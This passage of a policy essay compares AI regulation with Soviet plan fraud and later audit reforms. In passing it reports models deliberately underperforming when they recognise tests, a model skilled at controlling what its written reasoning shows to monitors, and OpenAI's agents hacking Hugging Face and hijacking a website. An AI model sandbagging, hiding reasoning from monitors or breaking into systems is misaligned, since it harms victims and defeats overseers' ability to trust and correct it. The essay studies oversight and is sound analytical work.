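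Models can also recognise when they are being tested and perform differently as a result. Google's assessment of weapons risks covers this possibility under "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

### Tests that expire

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too high to distinguish between them.

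If a legislator had set a cut-off of 50 percent in July 2025, it would have been ten times the best score at the time, and a model would have passed it within 14 months. Laws can take longer than that to come into force. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

A trigger can remain useful after its benchmark saturates. If a test shows that a model can help someone build a weapon, the ability is dangerous whether one model has it or fifty do, and the rule should cover all fifty. Saturation is a problem when legislators use a hard test as a proxy for being one of the most advanced models. Mathematics scores are mostly proxies of this kind. Once cheap models pass the test, the rule covers companies it was never meant for.

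Saturation is less of a problem for an index, because its managers can add harder tests as models approach full marks on the old ones. But they would need very hard tests to measure a model near 205. In the simplified formula, a model at 200 gets 88 percent on the hard test and a model at 205 gets 92 percent. If the answer key were wrong on 5 percent of the questions, those errors alone would lower a model's score by about as much as this 4-point gap. Epoch has started an initiative to audit benchmarks, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Lorica points out that pretraining loss has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, which is part of its appeal as a basis for limits.

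The opposite problem is an ability that no test yet measures. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better than any model current in October 2026 at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because researchers had not yet built the benchmark. The ability matters to anyone who relies on written reasoning to monitor a model.

### Triggers compared with compute thresholds

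That gap is one of the best arguments for compute thresholds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not seen in existing ones. A rule based on compute covers such a model before anyone knows what to test for. The developer can also work out in advance whether the rule will apply, and the number of operations doesn't depend on how hard the tester tries. Two people who agreed on what to count would never differ sevenfold over a training run, the way AISI's results of 2 hours and 14 hours did for the best models on the same set of tasks.

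Supporters of capability triggers can answer that an accurate count of training operations is little use if operations are the wrong thing to measure. A capability score would cover the frontier models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a developer could not avoid it by using a better training method. If a developer stayed below the cut-off by making a model that really was weaker, the rule would have achieved its purpose.

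Heim and Koessler's argument that evading a compute threshold defeats itself applies better to capability, provided the score is accurate. But a developer can make a strong model look weak much more easily than it can actually weaken it. If developers choose which version is tested, which tests are used and the token limit, compute is probably the better trigger. If an independent tester has the finished model and a large enough budget, capability is better. Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows for both, so a developer trying to avoid it would have to keep its compute down and also get through the Commission's own evaluations.

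## When supervisors also want good numbers

An outside evaluation catches gaming only if the evaluator is willing to report bad news, and many Soviet supervisors weren't. Supervisors become complicit when they are judged by the same number as the people whose reports they should check, even if no one offers a bribe or discusses it.

Suppose a district official oversees ten farms, each with a plan to deliver 100 tons of grain, and one delivers only 80. If the official reveals the shortfall, the district reports 98 percent of its plan, so he has failed too. If he lets the farm record 100 tons, the district reports 100 percent.

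Harrison describes this incentive among the local party and government officials who directly supervised managers. These officials had to report that the plans they oversaw were going smoothly to win promotion or avoid criticism, so they were willing accomplices in fraud. Managers counted on this, and Harrison, drawing partly on Berliner, notes that a manager had to know which rules to break and who would cover for him.

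Sometimes the supervisors organised the fraud themselves. In December 1958, officials in Krasnyi Kholm, a district north of Moscow, saw that they would miss their plan for 38.4 tons of dairy products. They told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send buyers to shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms bought 1.5 tons at the retail price and sold it to the state a second time at the lower procurement price. The agricultural inspectorate advised the farms' accountants not to obstruct the payments.

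Supervisors also made money in Cheliabinsk, where officials accepted flats without roofs. In 1959 the city executive illegally cut its own construction plan, failed to complete even the smaller plan properly, and then shared out a million-ruble bonus for achieving it. When newspapers criticised the housing, the provincial party defended the people responsible.

Party investigators implicated 454 people in Harrison's proven cases, and 92 of them (20%) worked above the enterprise, in the local party, local government or a ministry. Among the 163 defendants in the trials of 1946–47, only nine (about 6%) did. The two sets cover different cases, so the comparison is rough, but Harrison also found that superiors who knew about a fraud rarely stood trial with the manager. A Soviet statistical official complained in 1989 that action against false reports was "concentrated on petty targets, on enterprises".

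### The Riazan affair

In December 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. National meat deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader of the rural province of Riazan, promised to triple his province's deliveries in a single year. Khrushchev publicly endorsed the promise, and other provinces made ambitious promises too.

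Reported deliveries rose sharply at first. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as already made and counted the same meat more than once as it circulated between provinces.

The circulation could work for one province but not for all of them. Suppose two provinces each produce 50 tons of meat and have each promised 100. The first delivers its own 50 tons plus the second's 50 tons, which it buys from the shops. If the second does the same with the first's meat, both report 100 tons. The state records 200 tons, but only 100 existed, and the shops are empty.

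The farms paid for this by buying at high prices and selling at low ones. Harrison cites the historian Oleg Khlevniuk's finding that on 1 October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and owed 350 million. Many couldn't pay their peasants, who stopped coming to work.

The scandal became public in January 1961. By the time it was over, Larionov had shot himself, other regional leaders were in disgrace, and a few had gone on trial. In May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. Khrushchev kept his job until October 1964, but Leonid Brezhnev called the affair "a shameful business" when preparing the speech that triggered Khrushchev's removal.

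Khrushchev's endorsement made the problem much worse. A district official who covered for a farm still had to worry about somebody higher up. But once Khrushchev had publicly praised Larionov's promise, anyone who questioned the figures was also questioning the country's leader.

### Was lying better than obeying?

Harrison makes an uncomfortable argument about Riazan: given Khrushchev's promises, the lies probably did less harm than honest fulfilment would have done.

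Suppose a province has 100,000 cattle and the herd grows by 30 percent a year before slaughter. Farms can slaughter 30,000 animals every year without shrinking the herd. Then the plan's slaughter target triples to 90,000.

| Response | Slaughtered this year | Invented | Herd left | Sustainable slaughter next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 90,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 12,000 |
| Lie | 30,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |

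A province that honestly triples its meat deliveries by slaughtering more animals can do so only once, and then delivers 60 percent less than before. Riazan both slaughtered and cheated, and its consumers would have been worse off in the long run if Larionov had slaughtered more and cheated less.

The best response was to correct the plan, but that required a leader to admit a mistake, and Harrison suggests that everyone could prefer a lie to admitting one. Even when a lie was the better choice for a farm that year, it could prolong the policy that had made it necessary, because it made the plan look achievable. Other provinces then had more reason to copy the plan, and Khrushchev had less reason to drop it.

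An AI rule could create the same situation by demanding evidence that nobody knows how to produce. Suppose a law forbids the release of a model until its developer proves that it will never deceive its monitors. No existing test can prove that. The developer might submit a weak argument, and the agency might accept it because the alternative is to halt the industry. Both could think this was the sensible outcome, but legislators would believe that developers had solved the problem.

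### Light punishment and rare campaigns

Soviet law treated plan fraud as a serious crime, but the party usually treated it as a disciplinary matter. Four in five party cases ended in reassignment or something milder, such as a reprimand, and investigators considered prosecution in only one in seven. Yet the average loss in the party cases was more than ten times the average in cases that went to trial. Harrison found no relationship between the punishment and the size of the fraud, its type or the number of people involved.

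The party had reasons to be lenient. Experienced managers were scarce, and their superiors often couldn't tell whether a manager had broken a rule to enrich himself or to get the job done. An official could also keep the evidence for later use, because a manager with a guilty secret was easier to control.

Every so often the leniency stopped. Between October 1946 and January 1947, courts tried 249 people for plan fraud and convicted 242. Most went to prison for up to ten years, and four were sentenced to death. The campaign then faded, and by June 1947 Russia's justice minister was asking permission to stop sending monthly reports because there were hardly any new cases.

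Even during the campaign, enforcement was uneven. The fifth of the population living nearest to Moscow accounted for half of the party investigations but less than a tenth of the trials. Harrison suspects that managers near the capital had better connections or mattered more to the regime.

The less often false reports are punished, the larger the penalty must be to deter them. Suppose a false report earns a director a 300-ruble bonus. If one false report in ten is punished, a penalty of just over 3,000 rubles makes lying unprofitable. If only one in 1,000 is punished, the penalty has to exceed 300,000 rubles, which is 25 years' salary at 1,000 rubles a month. A prison sentence may deter as well as a fine that large, but officials hesitate to impose it on someone they need.

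Harrison also cites research showing that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity, and that people whose cheating goes unchallenged come to believe it doesn't matter. A director who had filed false reports for ten years without trouble would have found it hard to take the law seriously.

### Powers and penalties under AI laws

AI officials have to persuade governors, legislators and the public that their agency is working, and a low number of violations can look like good supervision. The Soviet record therefore suggests that they will:

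1. count filings or completed evaluations as success;
2. choose thresholds that make compliance look high;
3. avoid findings that would embarrass a flagship company or cost them access to it;
4. enforce in bursts after scandals.

The strength of these temptations depends partly on what an agency can do. The table compares the four sets of rules for a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue.

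| | Who supervises | Outside check on the developer | Maximum fine | Enforcement record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation (0.005 percent of revenue) | Law in force since January; state has sued OpenAI |
| New York | Department of Financial Services | No compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million (0.015 percent) | None possible until January 2027 |
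| Illinois | Emergency management agency, with the attorney general | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million (0.015 percent) | None possible until January 2027 |
| EU | European Commission | Commission may evaluate models itself | 3 percent, or $600 million | Powers only four months old |

The American fines are tiny. Brookings gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, which would pay for about 13 minutes of compute at the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026. If compliance costs $2 million, a single $1 million fine doesn't make complying worthwhile, even if the company is certain to be punished. In Europe, a one-in-300 chance of the maximum fine would make it worthwhile. Repeated violations can multiply the American figures, and a company may fear the bad publicity more than the fine.

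There is little evidence on staffing yet. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability programme. According to KPMG, Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, which should help pay for staff. But agencies have to hire from a small pool. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* has 13 authors, one of whom now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic. One of its five advisers has gone to OpenAI. Officials who may later want a job at a company have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

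### Do AI agencies show the Soviet pattern?

If five large developers in California each send the Office of Emergency Services four summaries a year of the risks from their internal use of AI, the office can truthfully report that it received all 20, even if none is useful.

Outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. *SB 53* exempts these summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the office must also leave trade secrets and security-sensitive details out of its reports to the Legislature. These protections are reasonable, but they make the number of filings one of the easiest things to publish. The office's yearly reports start in 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it will measure its success. A report that included the number of filings officials had questioned or sent back would count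 against the prediction.

**Choosing a flattering threshold.** Suppose an agency can evaluate 10 models a year and its threshold covers 30, so it evaluates a third of them. If it gets the threshold raised until only 10 are covered, it can announce that it evaluates every frontier model without doing any more work. Cheliabinsk's city executive did much the same when it cut its own construction plan.

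California's incident-reporting rule already produces a flatteringly low count. Mission Local reports that a state official told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that the rule didn't cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why that reading is plausible. California, New York and Illinois define the same four kinds of reportable incident in the same words, and three of them require actual harm, meaning at least bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The hack may have met some of these conditions, but probably not all.

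So the state could report perfect compliance with its incident rule in a year when AI agents broke into another company's systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Complicity would produce a similar result, but the motive is missing. Legislators wrote the definition, not the office. An official also described the law's weakness to a legislative committee, which someone trying to hide it would be unlikely to do.

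**Protecting a flagship company.** California has good reason to want OpenAI to succeed there. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) listed a commitment to stay in the state among the concessions Bonta had won when he accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025. A few months later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the group claimed that a new model had reached OpenAI's own "high risk" level for cybersecurity and that the company had released it without the safeguards its framework required.

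But on 16 November 2026 the same attorney general sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. This is the best evidence so far against the prediction, because a Soviet provincial secretary who had helped keep a prize factory in his province would have been very unlikely to put its director on trial.

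Access is a bigger problem for evaluators who can't compel a company to cooperate. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the hack, but only for events over 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They still published a worrying report, but the public learned much less from it about the company's own failures than about its agents' behaviour. An agency without investigative powers would have to bargain over similar terms.

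California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, but even a subpoena may not be enough to get the facts quickly. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state's lawsuit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. A court has yet to decide whether it did.

The prediction that supervisors will **enforce in bursts** fits California best. Bonta's office sent Elon Musk's xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. The office's investigation of OpenAI, the subpoena and the lawsuit all came within four months of Hugging Face disclosing the hack.

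A competent prosecutor would also follow up a scandal, so the timing alone proves little. The Soviet campaign stands out because prosecutions fell almost to nothing in under a year. California will look similar if its interest fades once the OpenAI case is over. If it brings routine cases in 2027 and 2028 over missing or misleading reports that never made the news, the prediction will have failed.

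### Why complicity is harder to sustain in a democracy

Stalin knew that supervisors covered for managers, so he assigned a few separate bodies to find the truth, including the statistical agency and the party's control commission. But they all answered to the same leadership, and the commission went easy on people the party valued. No opposition party, independent newspaper or court could embarrass Khrushchev with Riazan's false figures.

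The response to the OpenAI hack was very different. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Within a month, legislators publicly questioned state officials. Journalists then linked OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in which its agents had hijacked a German website. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers from the company. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports of a federal investigation. If California had wanted to protect OpenAI, it would have had to explain why so many others were investigating.

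Rivalry between authorities can also make a supervisor more lenient. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. A state agency may therefore go easy on a company to avoid a conflict with the federal government, even if the agency's officials want to be strict.

California depends heavily on outsiders to find violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

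Outsiders learned of the hack because it had a victim. If an agency accepts an undercount of training compute, courts, legislators and journalists may never hear about it, because an undercount has no victim.

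## What limited gaming in the past

To stop managers from gaming their targets, the Soviet authorities rewrote the bonus formula, put outside inspectors in factories and gave a few agencies the job of finding out the truth. Most of these remedies worked less well than the authorities had hoped, although military inspection had some success. Better measurements of similar remedies come from outside planned economies, or from long after the Soviet one ended.

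### Paying managers to reveal their capacity

Under the usual bonus scheme, a director gained by persuading planners that the factory could make very little. In 1971 the Soviet government began to introduce a scheme that rewarded directors for ambitious targets, and made it compulsory for every enterprise. Weitzman worked out the new scheme's logic in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

A simpler answer would have been to drop targets and pay for whatever a factory made. Weitzman explains that planners couldn't do this because they had to know in advance roughly what each factory would deliver. A tractor plant that receives too few bearings has to stop work, and it has little use for extra bearings that it didn't expect. The scheme therefore kept the target but let the manager choose it:

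1. Planners announce a tentative target, a bonus fund for meeting it, and three rates called α, β and γ.
2. The manager proposes a target. The fund grows by β for each unit above the tentative target and shrinks by β for each unit below it.
3. At the end of the year, the fund gains α for each unit made beyond the proposal, or loses γ for each unit short of it.

The scheme works only if α is smaller than β and β is smaller than γ. Official instructions put α at least 30 percent below β, and γ at least 30 percent above it. Suppose the rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 thousand rubles a ton, and the fund is 40,000 rubles for a tentative target of 100 tons. A manager who knows that the factory will make 110 tons has these choices:

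| Proposed target (tons) | Fund after the proposal (rubles) | Adjustment at year end (rubles) | Final bonus (rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40,000 | +2,000 | 42,000 |
| 110 | 44,000 | None | 44,000 |
| 120 | 48,000 | −8,000 | 40,000 |

Managers earn the most by proposing the output they expect to produce. They lose β − α for each ton they propose below that amount and γ − β for each ton they propose above it.

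Real managers don't know their output in advance, so they have to decide how much risk to take. Consider a manager who is thinking of raising the proposal by one ton:

1. If the factory reaches the higher target, that ton earns β instead of α, a gain of β − α.
2. If the factory falls short, the manager gains β for the promise and loses γ for breaking it, a net loss of γ − β.
3. Let p be the probability of missing the target. The manager should keep raising the proposal until the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens when (1 − p)(β − α) = p(γ − β).
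4. Solving for p gives p = (β − α)/(γ − α).

With the rates above, p is 0.2/0.6, or one third. If the factory is equally likely to make any amount between 90 and 120 tons, the manager should propose 100. The expected bonus is then 40,000 rubles, compared with 39,000 for a proposal of either 90 or 110.

Planners could choose how cautious to make managers. If they raised γ from 0.8 to 1.4, a manager who made the best proposal would miss it only one time in six, which might suit a steel mill whose customers would have to stop work without its steel. Weitzman thought each rate should reflect the real value of a promised ton, a surprise ton or a missing ton, but he saw no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates. He also found that managers who dislike risk propose less than the formula implies.

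This calculation is limited because it covers only one period. A manager who reveals that the factory can make 110 tons earns an extra 4,000 rubles. But if planners then raise the tentative target to 110 tons and leave the fund at 40,000 rubles, the factory has to make 110 tons to earn what it used to earn for 100. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) began to analyse this ratchet effect by adding a second period, in which planners adjust the tentative target to past performance.

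The Soviet rules tried to limit the ratchet by fixing targets and rates for five years. A manager who revealed the extra ten tons in the first year of a plan could collect 4,000 rubles five times before planners responded, but one who waited until the last year could collect it only once. This protection was doubtful because, as Weitzman noted, the instructions contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had tinkered with earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises.

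He called the scheme a clever innovation but wanted to see how it worked in practice. *The Socialist Economic System*, a set of university lecture slides, says it failed because planners raised the next target. The slides say a similar scheme worked at IBM because companies in a market economy compete for managers. A manager whose employer punished honesty could leave, whereas a Soviet manager could work only for the state. This explanation is plausible, but the slides give no figures for either case. A mathematical proof shows that the scheme works under certain conditions, but there is very little data on what happened when planners violated them.

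### Military inspectors in defence factories

The Soviet armed forces could refuse shoddy goods that ordinary shoppers had to accept. Harrison and Simonov's *Voenpriemka* (2000) describes how the defence ministry began in 1930 to station its representatives in the factories that supplied it. By 1940 it had 20,281 of them, perhaps 30 to 50 at a typical plant. They could observe production, read factory records, test the goods and reject them.

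Every factory already had a quality department, but the director could usually overrule it. The director could also dismiss the department's chief, but not a military representative. *Quality, experience, and monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) describes a quality chief at an armament factory who refused to pass defective goods without written orders from the director. The director backed down but dismissed him two months later.

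Military representatives rejected output that factories' own inspectors had passed. In the first nine months of 1940, munitions factory no. 184 produced 6.6 million shell cases. The factory's inspectors scrapped 2.74 percent of them. The military representative then scrapped a further 10.5 percent, so the factory had been ready to supply the army with nearly 700,000 bad shell cases. At two armament factories in 1946–47, the military rejected more than 40 percent of output.

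Such high rates show that the representatives did their job, but also that factories kept making bad goods. Markevich and Harrison explain this with a model in which the army rejects more goods the further quality falls below its expectations, and industry responds to rejections by raising quality in the next period. Quality settles above the level industry would choose, but the rejection rate never falls to zero, because without the threat industry would lower quality again. Industry also tolerates some rejections because they lead the army to expect less.

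Winning over the inspector was an easier way for managers to pass inspection than making better weapons. By 1933 defence factories commonly paid military representatives bonuses, usually based on the quantity of goods they accepted. The government banned the payments in 1934. In 1938 the defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, had to ban gifts of flats, furniture and cars as well, and a new statute repeated the ban a year later.

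Markevich and Harrison found only one documented case of attempted bribery, which is weak evidence of honesty because many of the relevant files are missing or still secret. But the defence ministry had made its representatives harder to bribe. At one factory after the war, military officers earned up to 2,000 rubles a month, while staff in the quality department averaged 400. A quality inspector elsewhere complained that the military team needed 40 minutes a day to make decisions and could idle the rest of the time.

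The army's need for weapons limited the military representatives more than bribery did, because an army can't reject everything in the middle of a war. At tank factory no. 183, only 7 percent of the tanks the military accepted in 1942 were free of defects, and 49 percent were by 1945. Across the industry in July 1943, the representatives accepted 99 percent of the tanks supplied, often after repeated tests.

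Military representatives were also much less strict about delivery dates than about quality. In 1944 a representative and a factory director signed a cable reporting that the factory had fulfilled 101.5 percent of its April plan, though both knew that the total included some of May's output. Among the cases of fictitious output that the party's control commission uncovered, Markevich and Harrison found only two that military representatives had reported.

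The representatives also could not do much about prices. Managers kept them away from cost records on grounds of secrecy, and in 1935 the ministry paid 123,900 rubles a ton for a chemical that cost no more than 70,000 to make. Military inspection improved the quality of weapons because the army could test a shell itself, but it had no comparable way to find out what the shell had cost to make.

### Gospriemka and its retreat

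Mikhail Gorbachev tried to extend the same kind of inspection to civilian industry. After trials in 1986, *Gospriemka* ("state acceptance") began in January 1987 at about 1,500 enterprises, which made roughly a fifth of the country's industrial output. The inspectors were independent of the factories. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987) covers the program's first six months, drawing mainly on the Soviet press.

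The inspectors sent back so many goods that a typical backlog in January and February was 10 to 20 percent of production. Industrial output in those two months was lower than a year earlier, and growth for the first quarter was only 0.6 percent. Severe weather caused some of the decline.

Workers and managers lost their bonuses when inspectors rejected their output. The head of one work brigade complained that average earnings had dropped 30 percent, and Gorbachev admitted that workers at some plants had lost 20 to 30 percent of their wages. The press reported at least five work stoppages. At a Kazakh instruments plant, employees refused to work after inspectors rejected every truck scale they had made.

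In the second quarter, rejections fell by 20 percent and output growth recovered to 2.4 percent. Either better goods or more lenient inspection could explain those figures. The CIA saw some real improvements, such as new measuring equipment and workers who consulted technical standards for the first time in years. But it concluded that the recovery in machine building came from easier inspection rather than better products.

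Factories had quickly learned to evade the inspectors. One delayed its quality checks until dark, when defects were harder to see. At least four waited until the inspectors had gone home, then called workers back and shipped what those workers made. A director reused old acceptance stamps on rejected goods. Another plant sent the same faulty scales to an inspector four times in a day until he gave in.

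Officials also granted exemptions. The Vitebsk television factory persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and types of defects they would flag, and a plant near Moscow obtained more than 40 "temporary" changes to its technical documents. These exemptions were often reasonable, because factories couldn't make good products from the bad parts they received from suppliers outside the scheme. But they let the same products pass as before, now with a state stamp. A Moscow woman bought a stamped television whose legs were of different lengths and whose screen went blank after an hour and a half.

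The State Committee for Standards, which employed the inspectors, reported much better results. JPRS's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1988), an American government translation of the Soviet press, quotes a committee official, V. V. Tkachenko, as saying that in 1987 the inspectors sent back more than 13 billion rubles' worth of substandard goods, at a cost of no more than several tens of millions. The comparison makes the scheme look better than it was, since it leaves out lost output and the cost of repairs. The 13 billion figure also counts goods refused at first inspection, and refusing them does little good if the factory resubmits them unchanged.

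Quality remained a problem in 1988. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* cites a report that almost a quarter of the new machines supposed to meet world standards failed to do so. Harrison and Simonov call Gospriemka ineffective and explain that it couldn't copy the military system because defence factories had first claim on the best materials and staff, a priority the government couldn't give every factory.

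Military representatives worked for the organisation that would have to fight with the weapons, and complaints from the front could reach their superiors, whereas Gospriemka inspectors worked for the state, which wanted better televisions but also wanted the plan fulfilled. These inspectors had few allies when output fell.

### Agencies with the job of finding the truth

An inspector who sees a manager every day has to get along with him. Stalin's separate agencies for statistics, police work and party discipline kept more distance from managers, which sometimes helped expose gaming. For example, the party's control commission discovered that defence factories had filed false reports and that military representatives had helped conceal them.

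However, the commission had many other things to do. Harrison found 101 complaints of plan fraud in its files, only about five a year in a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories, so a manager had little reason to expect a visit.

The commission also wanted output. In 1940 it criticised the military representative at aircraft factory no. 126 for being too cautious, and in 1943 it told representatives to decide for themselves, in most cases, whether a deviation from the standards was acceptable, to avoid delaying supplies to the front. The 1943 instruction made sense during a war, but it meant that an agency responsible for uncovering deception was also pressing inspectors not to hold up deliveries.

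Some checkers were independent but had no way to confirm that reported work had been done. When builders finished a stage of work on a Soviet factory or housing block, bank officials had to validate the paperwork before paying. Harrison and Simonov explain that clients and builders often colluded, and that the banks had enough staff to audit documents but not to inspect building sites.

A dispute from 1946 suggests a better arrangement, in which agencies with different interests review a case jointly. The director of factory no. 188 complained to the central government that military representatives were scrapping good products. The state control ministry, the army's artillery administration and the armament ministry reviewed the case together and found that all the scrapped goods were substandard. The armament ministry's agreement made the finding more credible, because the ministry had its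 own plan to fulfil and would have gained from the opposite verdict. But this is one story, told by an official a year later, and nobody has shown that joint reviews made managers more honest in general.

### Automatic air-quality monitors in China

A more direct remedy is to take the measurement away from the people it judges. China did this with air pollution in the early 2010s. Local officials had been reporting their own cities' pollution to the central government, which judged them on those figures. A day with an air pollution index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day", so officials had a reason to report 99 instead of 101. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, found suspicious breaks in the reported data at that cut-off in about half the cities they studied.

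The government then installed automatic monitors that sent their readings directly to a national system. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied the switch at 654 monitoring stations. Reported concentrations of PM10 (airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across) rose 35 percent immediately after automation and stayed higher.

Cities changed their equipment on different dates, and the change would not have made the air a third dirtier that day. The jump therefore measures how far the old figures had been too low. A station that now reported 135 micrograms per cubic metre would previously have reported about 100, an understatement of 26 percent. Worse equipment may explain part of this, but ordinary measurement errors should make some readings too high and others too low, whereas the old errors, on average, favoured the officials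 by making the air look cleaner.

Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation made the official figures more accurate, which suggests that residents had been protecting themselves too little because they had believed the earlier figures.

Automated monitoring makes readings harder to falsify, but someone can still interfere with the instrument. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the air intakes of monitoring stations, and a court later sent them to prison. Local governments can also clean the air around a monitor more thoroughly than the rest of the city. These tricks take more effort than changing a number in a report, and they leave physical evidence.

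The study is much stronger evidence than anything from the Soviet archives, because it compares the same stations just before and after a single change. It shows automatic measurement made the reports more truthful, but it doesn't by itself show that the air became cleaner.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best test of auditing comes from India, a market economy, where the factories were privately owned and had no production plan to fulfil. The state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

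Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant could no longer reward or punish them.
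- Independent teams returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that only 7 percent of these plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, like the English ambulance times just under 8 minutes.

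Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. This is good evidence that the improvement came from how auditors were paid and checked rather than from their character.

The plants' actual emissions also fell, by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the usual variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme violations.

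Back-checks can deter false reports even when they cover a small share of the readings, because an auditor who routinely falsified readings would soon face one. If a second team repeats one reading in five, an auditor who falsifies a single reading has a 20 percent chance of having it checked, and one who falsifies ten has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them checked.

The experiment can't show exactly how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Chimney smoke is also fairly easy to measure, and a second team with the right instrument can repeat the reading, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether a hospital gives good care or a factory has spare capacity. And Gujarat's regulator was willing to act on the auditors' findings. Honest reports would have achieved much less if it had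 ignored them.

### Making the assessment harder to predict

Changing how an authority sets targets often replaces one kind of gaming with another. Bevan and Hood point out that basing each organisation's next target on its past performance strengthens the ratchet effect, while setting the same target for everyone leads organisations to crowd around that number. They therefore looked for remedies in how the authority checks performance and how much it tells managers beforehand.

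Bevan and Hood's first proposal is systematic, independent audit, which the English star ratings lacked. They call this gap an "audit hole" and suspect it may have suited ministers, who did not want to find out that their successes were partly false.

Occasional checks show what regular audits might have found. Auditors found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 hospital trusts, and reporting errors in at least one measure at 19 of the 41. An earlier National Audit Office investigation found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three of the nine had been doing so for about three years or more. Five of the nine cases emerged only after pressure from outsiders.

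The second proposal is to make assessment less predictable. Managers can plan around a measure if they know exactly what will be measured and when. When the government measured waiting times in accident and emergency departments over a period that hospitals knew in advance, doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during it. The recorded times may have been accurate, but they were a poor guide to waiting times in the rest of the year.

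Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the details of an assessment only after it has taken place. In a school exam, similarly, pupils know the syllabus but not the questions, so they have to study all of it. Suppose a hospital can afford extra staff for 13 weeks of the year. It can always look good if it knows which week inspectors will measure, but if they choose the week at random and keep it secret, the hospital has only a one-in-four chance of having the extra staff in that week.

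Air monitoring in the United States provides evidence that predictability matters. Many monitors took a reading only once every six days, on a published schedule. Using satellite data, Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that the air was about 1.6 percent dirtier on days without a reading. The effect is small, but it appeared in a country with strong courts and a free press, and it required no falsified figures.

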